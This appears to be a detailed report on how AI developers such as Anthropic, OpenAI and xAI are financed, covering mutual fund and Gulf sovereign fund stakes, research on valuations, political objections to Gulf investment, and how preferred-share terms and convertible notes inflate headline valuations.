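American law also limits how many shareholders an unlisted company can have before it must publish regular accounts. The limit was 500 for decades, until the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 raised it to 2,000, of whom no more than 499 can be non-accredited investors. Employees who received their shares as pay no longer count toward the limit.

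The old 500-shareholder limit mattered to companies that paid their staff in shares. Google was close to it before it listed in 2004. In January 2011 Facebook told investors that it expected to pass 500 shareholders that year and would then have to publish its accounts by April 2012. Once a company has to disclose its finances, it has less reason to avoid listing. Facebook listed in May 2012, about six weeks after the JOBS Act became law.

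The limit applies to holders "of record", meaning those named in the company's own register. A fund that buys shares on behalf of 300 people generally counts as one holder. Because of this and the exemption for employees, a company can have many thousands of people with a financial interest in its shares and still keep its accounts private.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the higher limit. Congress passed the JOBS Act partly to make listing easier for smaller companies, but Doidge and colleagues found that it had no lasting effect on the listing gap. One possible reason is that the Act also relaxed a rule that had pushed large private companies towards listing.

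### Whether more money raises prices

Plentiful private money may delay listings and also raise the price investors pay for the same kind of company. Gompers and Lerner (2000) tested the effect on price in *Money chasing deals?*, using venture investments from a period when the industry was far smaller. They found that venture funds made new investments at higher valuations when those funds received more money.

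Money also flows into venture funds when start-ups have better prospects, so prices and inflows could rise together even if neither caused the other. Gompers and Lerner allowed for each company's characteristics and for stock market prices at the time. They also used inflows into leveraged buyout funds, which buy established companies with borrowed money, to predict how much money venture funds would receive. Pension funds and other institutions often increase their investments in buyout and venture funds together, for reasons that have little to do with start-ups' prospects. Using these predictions, Gompers and Lerner still found that more money led to higher prices. The effect was largest in the states with the most venture activity.

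They also found that changes in valuations were unrelated to how well the companies eventually did. If investors had paid more because the companies were better, those companies should have been more successful. The finding suggests that the funds were competing for a limited number of attractive deals.

David Robinson of Duke University and a co-author found a similar pattern in the money that private equity funds, including venture funds, return to their investors. Years of heavy fundraising tend to come before years of low cash flows from the funds and low stock market returns. Doidge and colleagues give a reason why private prices might be too high. Investors who think a public company is overpriced can sell its shares short, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. This is hard to do with a private company, so the most optimistic investors have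 more influence on its price.

These findings make it likely that the inflow of money into AI has raised valuations, but they don't show by how much. Money also improves an AI developer's product more directly than it did for most 1990s start-ups. A developer that raises another $10 billion can buy more computing power and train a better model, so a large inflow may raise the company's actual value as well as its price. Competition among investors may also raise valuations less when a company can sell as many new shares as they want, whereas a 1990s start-up that needed $5 million had little use for $50 million.

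### Mutual funds as private investors

The extra money came increasingly from investors who had previously bought mainly listed shares. *Mutual Funds as Venture Capitalists?* (Chernenko, Lerner and Zeng, 2018) covers 742 funding rounds at 156 American companies that had reached a valuation of at least $500 million. Mutual funds took part in fewer than 5% of the rounds in 2010 and 2011, and in 40% in 2015 and 2016. Their holdings in these companies rose from less than $1 billion to more than $8 billion. The funds joined no seed rounds but about half of Series G rounds.

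Chernenko and colleagues read the certificates of incorporation, the public documents in which a company sets out the rights attached to each class of its shares. Mutual fund rounds gave investors fewer seats on the board. They were also less likely to include participating preferred shares, which let the holder take back the original investment and then share in what is left. In return, these rounds more often gave investors:

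- redemption rights, which let them ask the company to buy back their shares;
- a right to block a listing at a low price;
- an IPO ratchet, which gives them extra shares if the listing price is too low.

If an investor paid $100 a share with a guaranteed return of 20% and the shares listed at $80, the ratchet would turn each share into 1.5 shares, worth $120.

Mutual funds have reason to want these rights because their investors can withdraw money on any day, while private shares are hard to sell quickly. A listing at a low price also forces a fund to mark down its holding at once. The published version, by Chernenko, Lerner and Zeng (2020), found that funds with more stable money from investors were more likely to buy private shares.

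The study doesn't show that mutual funds negotiated these rights, because the funds may have chosen rounds that already offered them. The protection is also limited, since a company only has to buy back shares if it has enough money, and an AI developer in serious trouble would probably have spent most of its cash on computing power.

Kwon, Lowry and Qian (2018), in *Mutual Fund Investments in Private Firms*, looked at whether mutual fund money delays listings. They collected the holdings of 14 large fund families, including Fidelity, BlackRock and T. Rowe Price, and found investments in 270 private companies between 1995 and 2016. When mutual funds joined a round, they supplied 38% of the money on average. The rounds they joined were also larger. Among these companies, the median Series B round was $58 million with a mutual fund and $15 million without one.

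Mutual funds choose companies that are already doing well, so Kwon and colleagues needed to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the funds' choices. They used the connections of each company's venture investors, because a mutual fund is more likely to hear about a venture firm's companies if the two have already invested together in another company. They estimated that mutual fund money kept companies private for 1.8 years longer. The average time from first venture round to exit was 4.9 years. The calculation includes only companies that had listed or been sold by the time the data ended.

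Companies with mutual fund money stay private longer, but many still plan to list. Executives or investors at half of the still-private companies with such money had spoken publicly of plans for an IPO, compared with fewer than a tenth of similar companies without it. Mutual funds that invest early may also get more shares when the company lists. In a small sample, fund families that had invested before the IPO received shares in it in 64% of cases, compared with 21% for similar IPOs of companies they had not already invested in.

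In the published article, Kwon, Lowry and Qian considered three possible reasons why mutual funds invest in private companies: companies want to postpone a listing, mutual funds want better returns and IPO shares, and venture capitalists want to justify a higher valuation for companies they already own. They found that the first two played a significant role.

### Asset managers in AI rounds

Fidelity is one of the largest mutual fund investors in AI. Its first Anthropic shares came from the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in March 2024, according to *How Fidelity Built Its Anthropic Bet* (Welch, 2026). Three of its growth strategies had soon invested about $30 million in total. Fidelity was the only mutual fund company in Anthropic's March 2025 round, which valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and it has joined every round since. By autumn 2026, 50 Fidelity funds held a combined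 stake worth about $5 billion.

*Which Funds Have the Largest Stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI* (Welch, 2026) reports that Capital Group, which runs the American Funds, held about $10 billion of Anthropic at the end of September 2026, and puts mutual funds' total investment in OpenAI at only $3.5 billion. The totals are probably too low because T. Rowe Price does not give the data firm Morningstar details of its funds' private holdings.

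Hedge funds have taken a more prominent role. Coatue and Altimeter, which both buy listed and private shares, each helped lead one of Anthropic's 2026 rounds. D. E. Shaw Ventures, part of a hedge fund group, helped lead OpenAI's March round. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, also backed that round and invests in data centres with MGX.

Asset managers have a smaller role in the biggest AI rounds than in the rounds Kwon and colleagues studied. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied most of OpenAI's March round, so mutual fund money alone can hardly explain how the company stayed private. Ewens and Farre-Mensa had already found that mutual funds supplied a fairly small share of late-stage money, behind private equity funds and corporations. In AI, corporations are now by far the largest source.

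T. Rowe Price has invested $28.2 billion in 321 private companies since 2007, according to EconoTimes' *T. Rowe Price Closes First Late-Stage Private Fund at Approximately $880 Million* (2026). That is less than half of what Anthropic raised in May 2026.

### Public exposure before a listing

Most people who own part of a private AI company own it through an ordinary mutual fund, often without knowing it. The amounts are usually small. In August 2026 Fidelity Select Technology had 3.2% of its assets in Anthropic, or about $320 of a $10,000 investment. This was the largest proportion of any Fidelity fund, and only seven of the 50 Fidelity funds had more than 1%. Some funds had much more, such as the Tema Photonics & Optical ETF, an exchange-traded fund with more than 9% of its assets in Anthropic.

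An SEC rule prevents mutual funds from buying more hard-to-sell assets once these make up 15% of the fund. The rule limits the damage if many investors withdraw at once. A fund would then have to sell its listed shares first, which would leave the remaining investors with a larger proportion of private shares.

Other funds specialise in private companies. Some are closed-end funds, which issue a fixed number of shares that trade on an exchange. Investors can sell at any time, but the price buyers will pay can be very different from the value of the fund's holdings. Destiny Tech100, a closed-end fund whose holdings included SpaceX and OpenAI, listed in New York in March 2024. Within two weeks, investors were so keen to own private technology companies that its shares briefly traded at about 20 times the last reported value of the assets behind them.

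Wealthier investors can join private funds. T. Rowe Price raised about $880 million for a fund whose largest holdings include Anthropic. One of the vehicles for investing in the fund raised $179.9 million from 360 investors, an average of about $500,000 each. Before the 1996 Act, an American fund with 360 investors would have had to register and disclose its holdings.

Special-purpose vehicles are companies that pool money from several people to buy shares in a single business, often charging fees on top of the share price. Sometimes one vehicle buys a stake in another, which adds a layer of fees and makes it harder to check who owns the underlying shares. In August 2025 OpenAI warned that it would not recognise sales made without its consent, and that stakes bought that way would have no economic value to the buyers.

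Retirement savings could become a much larger source of money. American workers hold trillions of dollars in 401(k) plans, where employees choose from funds their employer has selected. The law doesn't ban private investments from these plans, but employers have mostly avoided offering them, partly because employees can sue over high fees or poor choices. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Labor Department to review its guidance and make it easier for plans to include private assets. Days later the department withdrew a 2021 statement that had discouraged most employers from offering private equity.

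Many workplace plans already offer Fidelity Contrafund, which bought its first Anthropic shares in February 2025, so some workers have a small stake without any change in the rules. The order could lead to funds that hold far more private assets. Supporters argue that this would give ordinary savers access to companies that now do much of their growing before they list. Gompers and Lerner's findings suggest that a large new flow of retirement money could raise the prices those savers pay.

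## Investment records of the Gulf sovereign funds

A sovereign wealth fund, unlike a mutual fund, has one client, the state that owns it, and can usually leave money in an unlisted company for years. The Gulf monarchies' funds grew mostly out of oil and gas income and together manage about $5.7 trillion, according to The National (2026). Their AI investments appear mainly in company announcements, which list the investors in a round but rarely how much each invested.

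### The funds and their stakes in AI developers

Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), owns several funds. The biggest is the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), which does not publish its total assets. Global SWF, a consultancy that tracks state-owned investors, estimates them at about $1.1 trillion. Mubadala is smaller, with $385 billion at the end of 2025, but makes more AI deals.

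In 2024 Mubadala and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, launched MGX to invest in AI. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs it, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). MGX wants to manage more than $100 billion, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports. It has raised $49 billion through an AI-focused fund, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*.

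MGX has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It joined OpenAI's October 2024 round and helped lead its March 2026 round. It helped lead Anthropic's February 2026 round and invested again in May. Neither MGX nor the companies disclosed how much it invested. Two days before Anthropic announced the February round, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing "hundreds of millions of dollars". Even $900 million would have bought less than a quarter of 1% of Anthropic at its $380 billion valuation.

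Abu Dhabi owned part of Anthropic before MGX co-led its $30 billion round. UAE Perspectives' *MGX Co-Leads $30 Billion Anthropic Funding Round* (2026) mentions a Mubadala investment in 2024. That year, a Mubadala company bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares in the FTX bankruptcy sale, which also gave Fidelity its first stake. The money went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic.

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is Qatar's $524 billion sovereign wealth fund (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI*, 2025). QIA (2025) announced in September 2025 that it had joined Anthropic's $13 billion round, at a valuation of $183 billion, but did not disclose how much it invested. It had invested in xAI in December 2024, and it also backed Builder.ai, a British start-up that collapsed in 2025. Its subsidiary Qai has formed a $20 billion joint venture with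 the asset manager Brookfield to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and elsewhere, according to S&P Global (2025).

The Kuwait Investment Authority, founded in 1953, is the oldest of these funds and manages roughly $1 trillion. It has not announced a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. In 2025 it joined BlackRock, Microsoft and MGX in a partnership that invests in data centres.

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, has nearly $1 trillion. Hancock (2026) reported in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* that PIF's AI company, HUMAIN, invested $3 billion in xAI's $20 billion round at the start of 2026. HUMAIN called itself a "significant" minority shareholder, but at the reported valuation of $230 billion it owned about 1.3% of xAI. When SpaceX bought xAI, HUMAIN's stake became SpaceX stock worth about $3.3 billion at the merger price.

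The Oman Investment Authority, with about $50 billion, invested in xAI in the same December 2024 round as Qatar.

| Fund | State | Assets | Known stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | target above $100 billion | all three | not announced |
| Mubadala | Abu Dhabi | $385 billion | Anthropic (2024) | about $500 million |
| QIA | Qatar | $524 billion | xAI (2024), Anthropic (2025) | not announced |
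| Kuwait Investment Authority | Kuwait | about $1 trillion | none announced | – |
| PIF, through HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia | nearly $1 trillion | xAI (2026), now SpaceX shares | $3 billion |
| Oman Investment Authority | Oman | about $50 billion | xAI (2024) | not announced |

### Singapore's and Norway's funds

Singapore's state investors, which do not depend on oil, have taken a more prominent part in Anthropic's rounds than those of any Gulf state. GIC, which manages the country's foreign reserves, led the February 2026 round and was one of six co-leads in May, when Temasek also joined.

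Norway's oil fund, at about $2 trillion, is larger than any Gulf fund but owns no stake in a private AI developer. Its rules bar it from investing in unlisted companies unless they are preparing to list, and in 2024 the government rejected the central bank's proposal to let it buy private shares more widely. The fund publishes every holding, and its AI exposure comes from listed companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Whether an oil-rich state buys private AI shares therefore depends in large part on what its government allows its fund to own.

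### How much sovereign money goes into AI

Global SWF produces the totals that newspapers quote most. It estimated that state-owned investors put $66 billion into AI and digitalisation in 2025, according to Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*. Mubadala invested $12.9 billion, Kuwait's fund $6 billion and Qatar's $4 billion, together just over a third of the total. Global SWF counts public pension funds as state-owned investors, and digitalisation covers more than AI.

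The best-known investment totals for the Gulf funds cover all industries. The seven main Gulf funds invested a record $126 billion in 2025, which was 43% of what state-owned investors spent worldwide. PIF accounted for $36.2 billion, most of it for the takeover of the video game company Electronic Arts. Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026) reports that Gulf funds invested $53.9 billion in 108 deals in the first half of 2026, and calls this an all-time high. Almost half of the money went to the United States, some of it to Anthropic and xAI.

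That can only have been a record for the first half of a year. *Gulf funds lead global deals* (Arab News) reported that funds from all of the Middle East and North Africa invested $56.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025, so the Gulf funds must have invested about $70 billion in the last three months to reach $126 billion by December. *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) later reported that Global SWF expected $136 billion for 2026 and ranked it the second-busiest year. But $136 billion is more than the $126 billion of the supposed record year, so Global SWF must have revised its 2025 total or changed which funds it counts.

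The Kuwaiti newspaper Al-Anba's *29 26 مليار دولار استثمارات الخليج بالتكنولوجيا* (2026) put the Gulf funds' worldwide investments in technology and digital infrastructure, a category closer to AI, at about $29.26 billion in the first ten months of 2026. If its definitions match Global SWF's, that is about a quarter of what the funds were on course to invest in all industries over those months.

Researchers at IE University in Spain separately counted 391 direct investments (purchases a fund makes itself) worth $404 billion in the 18 months to December 2025, according to DealStreetAsia's *Geopolitical shifts drive sovereign funds towards national priorities, study finds*. About a third of that, some $135 billion, was related to AI. Global SWF's $66 billion a year equals $99 billion over 18 months. The remaining difference is probably due to different definitions of an AI investment, since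 the university includes large data-centre projects such as Stargate.

The International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, an association to which many of the funds belong, also keeps a database of direct investments. Its review of investments from 2018 to 2025 found that funds were putting their money into fewer countries, mostly ones with large markets and institutions they trust, but still into a broad range of industries (IFSWF, 2026). This is some evidence that sovereign funds haven't abandoned diversification for AI. However, an index of concentration doesn't measure how many dollars went into AI, and a fund can own companies in many industries whose profits all depend on the same technology.

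### Investment during the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran attacked its Arab neighbours and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. The World Bank cut its forecast for the region's 2026 growth to 1.3%, from 4.4% the year before, according to The Times Kuwait, which put tourism losses at $32 billion.

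Many people expected the funds to keep more money at home, and DW's *No more big spenders* (2026) made that case in March. A Gulf official told Reuters reporters Mills, Uppal and Maccioni that governments would look at the balance sheet after the war and work out how to cover the losses. Semafor quoted Karen Young of Columbia University as saying the funds might take longer to make decisions while defence and reconstruction came first.

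Investment abroad continued. Semafor reported that the five biggest spenders in the Gulf invested almost $26 billion in March, April and May, a faster pace than their average over the previous five years. Global SWF found that only QIA had slowed down, by about $2 billion a quarter. This may be because Qatar ships its gas through the Strait of Hormuz, while Saudi Arabia and the UAE can send some of their oil by pipeline to ports outside it.

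The AI stakes follow the same pattern. MGX helped lead OpenAI's round a month into the war and joined Anthropic's in May. Anthropic did not name QIA among its investors that month, although it listed only the significant ones.

Large deals take months to arrange, so some of the spring's investments reflect decisions made before the war. This is a weaker explanation for the autumn's investments. Mubadala had invested $15.2 billion by the end of June and $26.2 billion by early October, even though the conflict had not ended. Semafor reported a signed peace deal in June, but on 20 November Al-Anba was still reporting Kuwait's condemnations of Iranian attacks.

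The war may still change where the funds invest. *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*, by Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute, describes L'imad, a newer Abu Dhabi fund with roughly $300 billion, as planning to spend billions on ports outside the strait. PIF's strategy for 2026 to 2030 sets aside one portfolio for the Saudi economy. But PIF had begun to rethink its most expensive domestic projects before the war, and ADIA has almost no investments at home, so a general retreat from foreign markets would require several funds to change policy.

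### Whether Gulf funds pay more

Gulf funds might accept higher prices than other investors because they want something besides profit, such as technology or influence. But they are unlikely to pay more per share than others in the same round, because investors in a round normally buy the same class of share at the same price. Anthropic announced a single valuation for its May round, whose investors included MGX, Sequoia, Fidelity and Blackstone.

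Gulf money could still raise the price for everyone by adding to demand, as Gompers and Lerner found for inflows to venture funds. Anthropic's rounds allow a rough comparison. The run-rates below come from the company, except the first, which comes from press reports.

| Anthropic round | Headline valuation | Run-rate revenue | Multiple | Gulf fund in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | about $1.4 billion | 44 | none named |
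| September 2025 | $183 billion | over $5 billion | under 37 | QIA |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 | MGX |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 | MGX |

Investors paid less for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue after Gulf funds invested, but that ratio usually falls as a company grows, and nobody knows what the price would have been without the funds. The size of their investments is better evidence of their effect on the price. If MGX put in less than $1 billion of February's $30 billion, Anthropic could probably have raised that amount from other investors at nearly the same price.

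xAI's round at the start of 2026 is a more plausible case of paying extra. HUMAIN supplied 15% of the money. The two companies had announced a plan in November 2025 to build a data centre of about 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia, so HUMAIN had a commercial reason to want xAI well funded. An investor in that position may tolerate a price that others would bargain down, though the deal records cannot show whether HUMAIN did.

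*The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds*, a 2013 article by Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar, examined more than 2,600 investments that 29 sovereign funds made between 1984 and 2007. It compared the price-earnings ratios (share price divided by yearly profit per share) of the industries the funds chose. Funds with politicians involved in their management tended to invest in industries with high ratios, where investors were paying a lot for each dollar of profit, and those ratios fell over the following year. Funds that used outside managers chose industries with lower ratios, which then rose.

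Politicians are closely involved in the Gulf funds. A national security adviser chairs MGX and a crown prince chairs PIF. The study found that politically run funds chose expensive industries, but it measured the price of whole industries, so it doesn't show that these funds paid more than others for the same company. The funds in the study as a group also tended to invest abroad when foreign shares were expensive. Yet the ratios of the foreign industries they bought into rose over the next year, while those of industries at home fell. If the same pattern held for AI, HUMAIN's and Qai's projects at home would be a bigger worry than MGX's stakes in San Francisco.

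*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015), by Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson, compares about a thousand sovereign fund investments in listed companies with similar investments by private investors. Share prices rose when a sovereign fund announced a stake, but by less than when a private investor did. Over the next three years, sales growth and return on assets (profit as a proportion of total assets) declined at the companies the sovereign funds had invested in.

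The discount was larger when the fund took a seat on the board, and when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. Bortolotti and colleagues concluded that political influence harms companies. The discount might also arise because funds pick companies that were about to do worse, although the results held after adjusting for company characteristics.

A stake of less than 1% in Anthropic, without a board seat, is very different from the cases where researchers found the most harm. Sales have grown very quickly at AI developers with Gulf shareholders, but there are too few of these companies to show what the investors contributed.

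### Why the funds invest

The simplest motive is profit. An Invesco survey of 144 institutions with about $29 trillion in assets found that Middle Eastern investors were leading a shift towards private markets and infrastructure, according to Semafor's *Sovereign wealth funds pivot to private markets and infrastructure* (2026). GIC and private asset managers, which have no oil economy to replace, bought the same shares at the same prices. By May 2026, QIA's Anthropic shares had risen on paper to roughly four and a half times their purchase price. This gain does not prove that the funds invested for profit, but profit is enough to explain their decisions.

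Gulf governments also want economies that can outlast oil. Hancock reports that Saudi Arabia wants AI to supply 12% of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything produced inside a country) by 2030, and the UAE wants 40% by 2031. These targets explain investment at home better than they explain buying shares in American companies. Profits that MGX makes on OpenAI add to Abu Dhabi's wealth but not to its GDP. Buying shares helps meet the targets only if it helps bring data centres, companies or skills to the Gulf.

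The evidence of a bargain is clearest in access to chips. The American government requires licences to export the most advanced AI chips to the Gulf. When the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership in May 2025, the White House said the UAE had committed to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home.

The main project in the UAE is Stargate UAE, a data centre that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Its planned capacity is 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and it is part of a campus in Abu Dhabi that could reach 5 gigawatts. The first Nvidia chips arrived in May 2026, and the partners planned to start the first 200 megawatts before the end of the year. Hancock puts the cost of the campus at about $30 billion, which probably covers only the first gigawatt, since AI data centres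 commonly cost tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt.

MGX owns shares in OpenAI, which is also a partner in Stargate UAE. This fits the idea that Abu Dhabi invests to obtain computing power. But Anthropic took MGX's money without building a data centre in the Gulf, so MGX's investments don't always bring one.

The last motive is good relations with Washington. In March 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. MGX aims to put up to 80% of its portfolio into American projects, according to UAE Perspectives, which promotes the country. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that the Gulf's money and speed help the United States build AI infrastructure faster.

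The spending records are less clear. Gulf funds put about $9 billion, or 17% of their investments, into China in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.3 billion from all the world's state-owned investors in 2025. In the first three months of the war, ADIA and PIF invested about $9.4 billion of their $13.4 billion in emerging markets, while Mubadala and QIA put nearly all of their money into developed ones. Abu Dhabi and Riyadh were therefore not treating investment as a simple reward for American support. The leading AI developers are mostly American, so a fund that cared only about profit would also invest in the United States.

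Javier Capapé, who edited the IE University study, believes governments now use their funds more often to carry out national strategies. He says factors outside the market matter more than at any time since the Cold War. Investments in data centres and chips support his view most clearly, because the governments have published targets and negotiated directly in those areas. Shares in AI developers are weaker evidence, because they fit both a national strategy and an ordinary search for high returns.

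### Objections to Gulf money

Critics worry about giving Gulf monarchies a share in a powerful technology because they don't hold free national elections with competing parties. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) set out the case against MGX. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, gives the UAE 18 points out of 100. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs G42, and researchers and journalists have linked him to the surveillance of dissidents, including through the messaging app ToTok. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi's stake made Anthropic's warnings about authoritarian AI look cynical.

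Anthropic's managers had argued over the issue internally. In 2024 the company refused Saudi money on national security grounds. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a message on 20 July 2025 that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He accepted that this would enrich "dictators". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business to follow.

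His main argument was that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without some of it Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with its rivals. He wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", according to the message as quoted by The American Bazaar. But he still opposed building large AI data centres in the Gulf, because they would put part of the AI supply chain in the hands of authoritarian governments.

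Amodei also saw that a passive investor could gain some "soft power", because a company will hesitate to offend a fund that might invest in its next round. His answer was to take money without conditions and refuse any later demands.

Whether that works depends on how much the company needs further investment. Anthropic raised $95 billion in its two rounds of early 2026, and the Gulf's known share was small. Qatar and Abu Dhabi could withdraw without endangering the company, so there is less reason to fear dependence on them. But this also weakens Amodei's own argument for taking Gulf money, since Anthropic could probably have managed without it. He couldn't have known in July 2025 how easily the company would raise money in 2026.

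The Intercept concedes that MGX's stake probably gives it little influence. It found internet records suggesting that staff at G42 and MGX have access to Claude, but any business customer can buy that access. The charge of hypocrisy is separate from the question of security, because Anthropic's warnings about authoritarian governments using AI could still be right even though it may have compromised its principles.

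American national security law distinguishes passive foreign stakes from active ones. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can review a foreign investor's minority stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to non-public technical information. It normally cannot review a small stake with none of these rights. Data centres raise a different problem, because the host state controls the land and power supply and could seize the chips. The war added a physical danger, since Iran has struck targets in countries that plan to host data centres.

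### What the records leave out

Most announcements omit the size of a fund's stake. Anthropic's S-1 may not disclose it either, because American rules require a prospectus to name only shareholders with more than 5% of a class of shares. At a valuation of $965 billion, an investor could hold more than $40 billion of the company without being named. A sovereign fund can also invest through someone else's venture or hedge fund, and the announcement then names only that fund's manager.

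State and private money are also hard to separate. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, invested in SpaceX in 2022. Because it is a listed company rather than a sovereign fund, lists of sovereign investors may leave it out. Kuwaiti law restricts what officials can reveal about the country's fund, and GIC doesn't publish its total assets. Capapé called the $404 billion in his study "the tip of the iceberg".

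Members of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds accept 24 voluntary principles. One asks funds to invest for financial return and to publish any other considerations that affect their decisions. A fund can state a broad national purpose and still keep the terms of each deal private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a fund was paying only for shares or also for a promise of chips, a future data centre or early access to a model.

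## What a headline valuation measures

An investor in a private round negotiates terms as well as a price. The terms determine who gets paid first if the company does badly, what happens if it goes public at a low price, and how many ordinary shares each preferred share converts into. A headline valuation applies the price of the newest shares to every share. Because the newest shares usually carry the best terms, the headline figure is usually higher than the value of the whole company.

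### What preferred shareholders can claim

The most common protection is the liquidation preference, which normally equals what the investors paid. When someone buys the company, preferred holders can take that amount or convert their shares into common shares and split the sale price with the other shareholders. They convert if the sale price is high enough that doing so pays them more.

Suppose a company has 90 million common shares and sells 10 million preferred shares at $100 each. The headline valuation is $10 billion. Suppose also that a buyer will eventually pay either $15 billion or $500 million for the company, with equal probability.

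| | Sale at $15 billion | Sale at $0.5 billion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each preferred share receives | $150 | $50 | $100 |
| Each common share receives | $150 | $0 | $75 |
| All shares together | $15 billion | $0.5 billion | $7.75 billion |

In the bad sale, the preferred holders have a claim to $1 billion, so they take the entire $0.5 billion. Their shares are worth the $100 they paid, but a common share is worth only $75. The company is worth $7.75 billion, which the headline valuation overstates by 29%. Without the preference, every share would receive $5 in the bad sale, and investors would pay only $77.50 per share. Founders can therefore get a higher headline valuation for the same business by offering investors better protection.

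Other terms widen or narrow the gap:

- **Participation.** Participating preferred shares would receive $240 each in the $15 billion sale instead of $150, because their holders get the $100 back as well as a share of the rest.
- **Seniority.** Suppose 10 million of the other shares are older preferred shares with a claim to $50 each. If the newest investors rank first, they still get $50 a share in the bad sale. If the two groups rank equally, they split the $0.5 billion in proportion to their claims, and the newest investors get about $33.
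- **Protection against cheaper rounds.** Suppose the company later sells 20 million shares at $50. Under a "full ratchet", each $100 preferred share now converts into two common shares. The more usual "weighted average" formula also considers how many cheap shares the company sold, and here it gives about 1.09 common shares.

Preferred shares usually convert into common shares automatically when a company lists, which ends the liquidation preference. Some investors therefore ask for a guaranteed return at the IPO. Chernenko and colleagues found this term, called a ratchet, in many mutual fund rounds. Gornall and Strebulaev use the payments company Square as an example. Investors paid $15.46 a share in October 2014, at a headline valuation of $6 billion, and the company promised them stock worth at least $18.56 a share at a listing. Square listed in November 2015 at $9 a share, so each of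 their preferred shares converted into slightly more than two common shares, which diluted the other shareholders.

### Notes that turn into shares

A convertible note is a loan that later becomes shares, often at a discount to the next round's price or at a capped price. Technology companies that invest in AI developers have used these notes heavily. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through them from 2023 to 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and the notes are now converting into nonvoting preferred shares.

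Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page from a broker in private shares, lists four blocks of shares in Anthropic's May 2026 round. Two of them, totaling 101 million shares, sold at $589.01 a share. The other two, totaling 163 million shares, were priced at $20.93 and $50.48 a share. At the $589.01 that other investors paid, those 163 million shares were worth $96 billion, but their holders had paid about $5.5 billion.

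Forge does not explain the low prices, but notes are the most likely reason. The $50.48 price is 10% below the $56.09 that investors paid in March 2025, and the same 10% gap appears between blocks in other Anthropic rounds. Anthropic probably received the money for the low-priced shares when it sold the notes. The announced $65 billion is the total of all four blocks, and investors who paid the full price put in about $59.5 billion of it. They bought roughly 6.2% of the company, slightly less than the 6.7% that the announced total implies.

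Convertible notes also make the share count uncertain. Before the notes converted, a headline valuation that left out their 163 million shares would be $96 billion lower, or about a tenth. The notes become more valuable as the share price rises, and Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this caused most of the company's accounting loss in the first half of 2026.

### How far headlines overstate value

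Gornall and Strebulaev calculated the gap between reported and estimated value for 135 American unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They used the legal filings that set out the rights of each class of share to calculate what each class would receive at any given sale or listing price. They then modelled how a company's value might change before its investors cash out, assuming annual volatility of about 90%, compared with the usual 15 to 20% for a broad stock market index. Finally, they found the total company value at which the newest shares would be worth what investors had paid.

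Gornall and Strebulaev found that reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and more than twice fair value for 14 companies. At the average gap, a company with a reported valuation of $1.48 billion would be worth $1 billion. Common shares were overvalued by 56%, according to Poets&Quants (2020), and almost half the companies fell below the $1 billion unicorn threshold when measured at fair value. In 30% of the companies, the most recent investors ranked ahead of all others; in 24%, they could block an IPO at a low price; and in 15%, they were guaranteed a return in an IPO.

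Square was one of the extreme cases. In an earlier version of the study, the model valued it at $2.2 billion when its headline valuation was $6 billion, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). Just before the listing it was worth $2.66 billion, much closer to the model's estimate. This is only one company, and some of the fall may reflect worse prospects, since the listing came thirteen months after the round.

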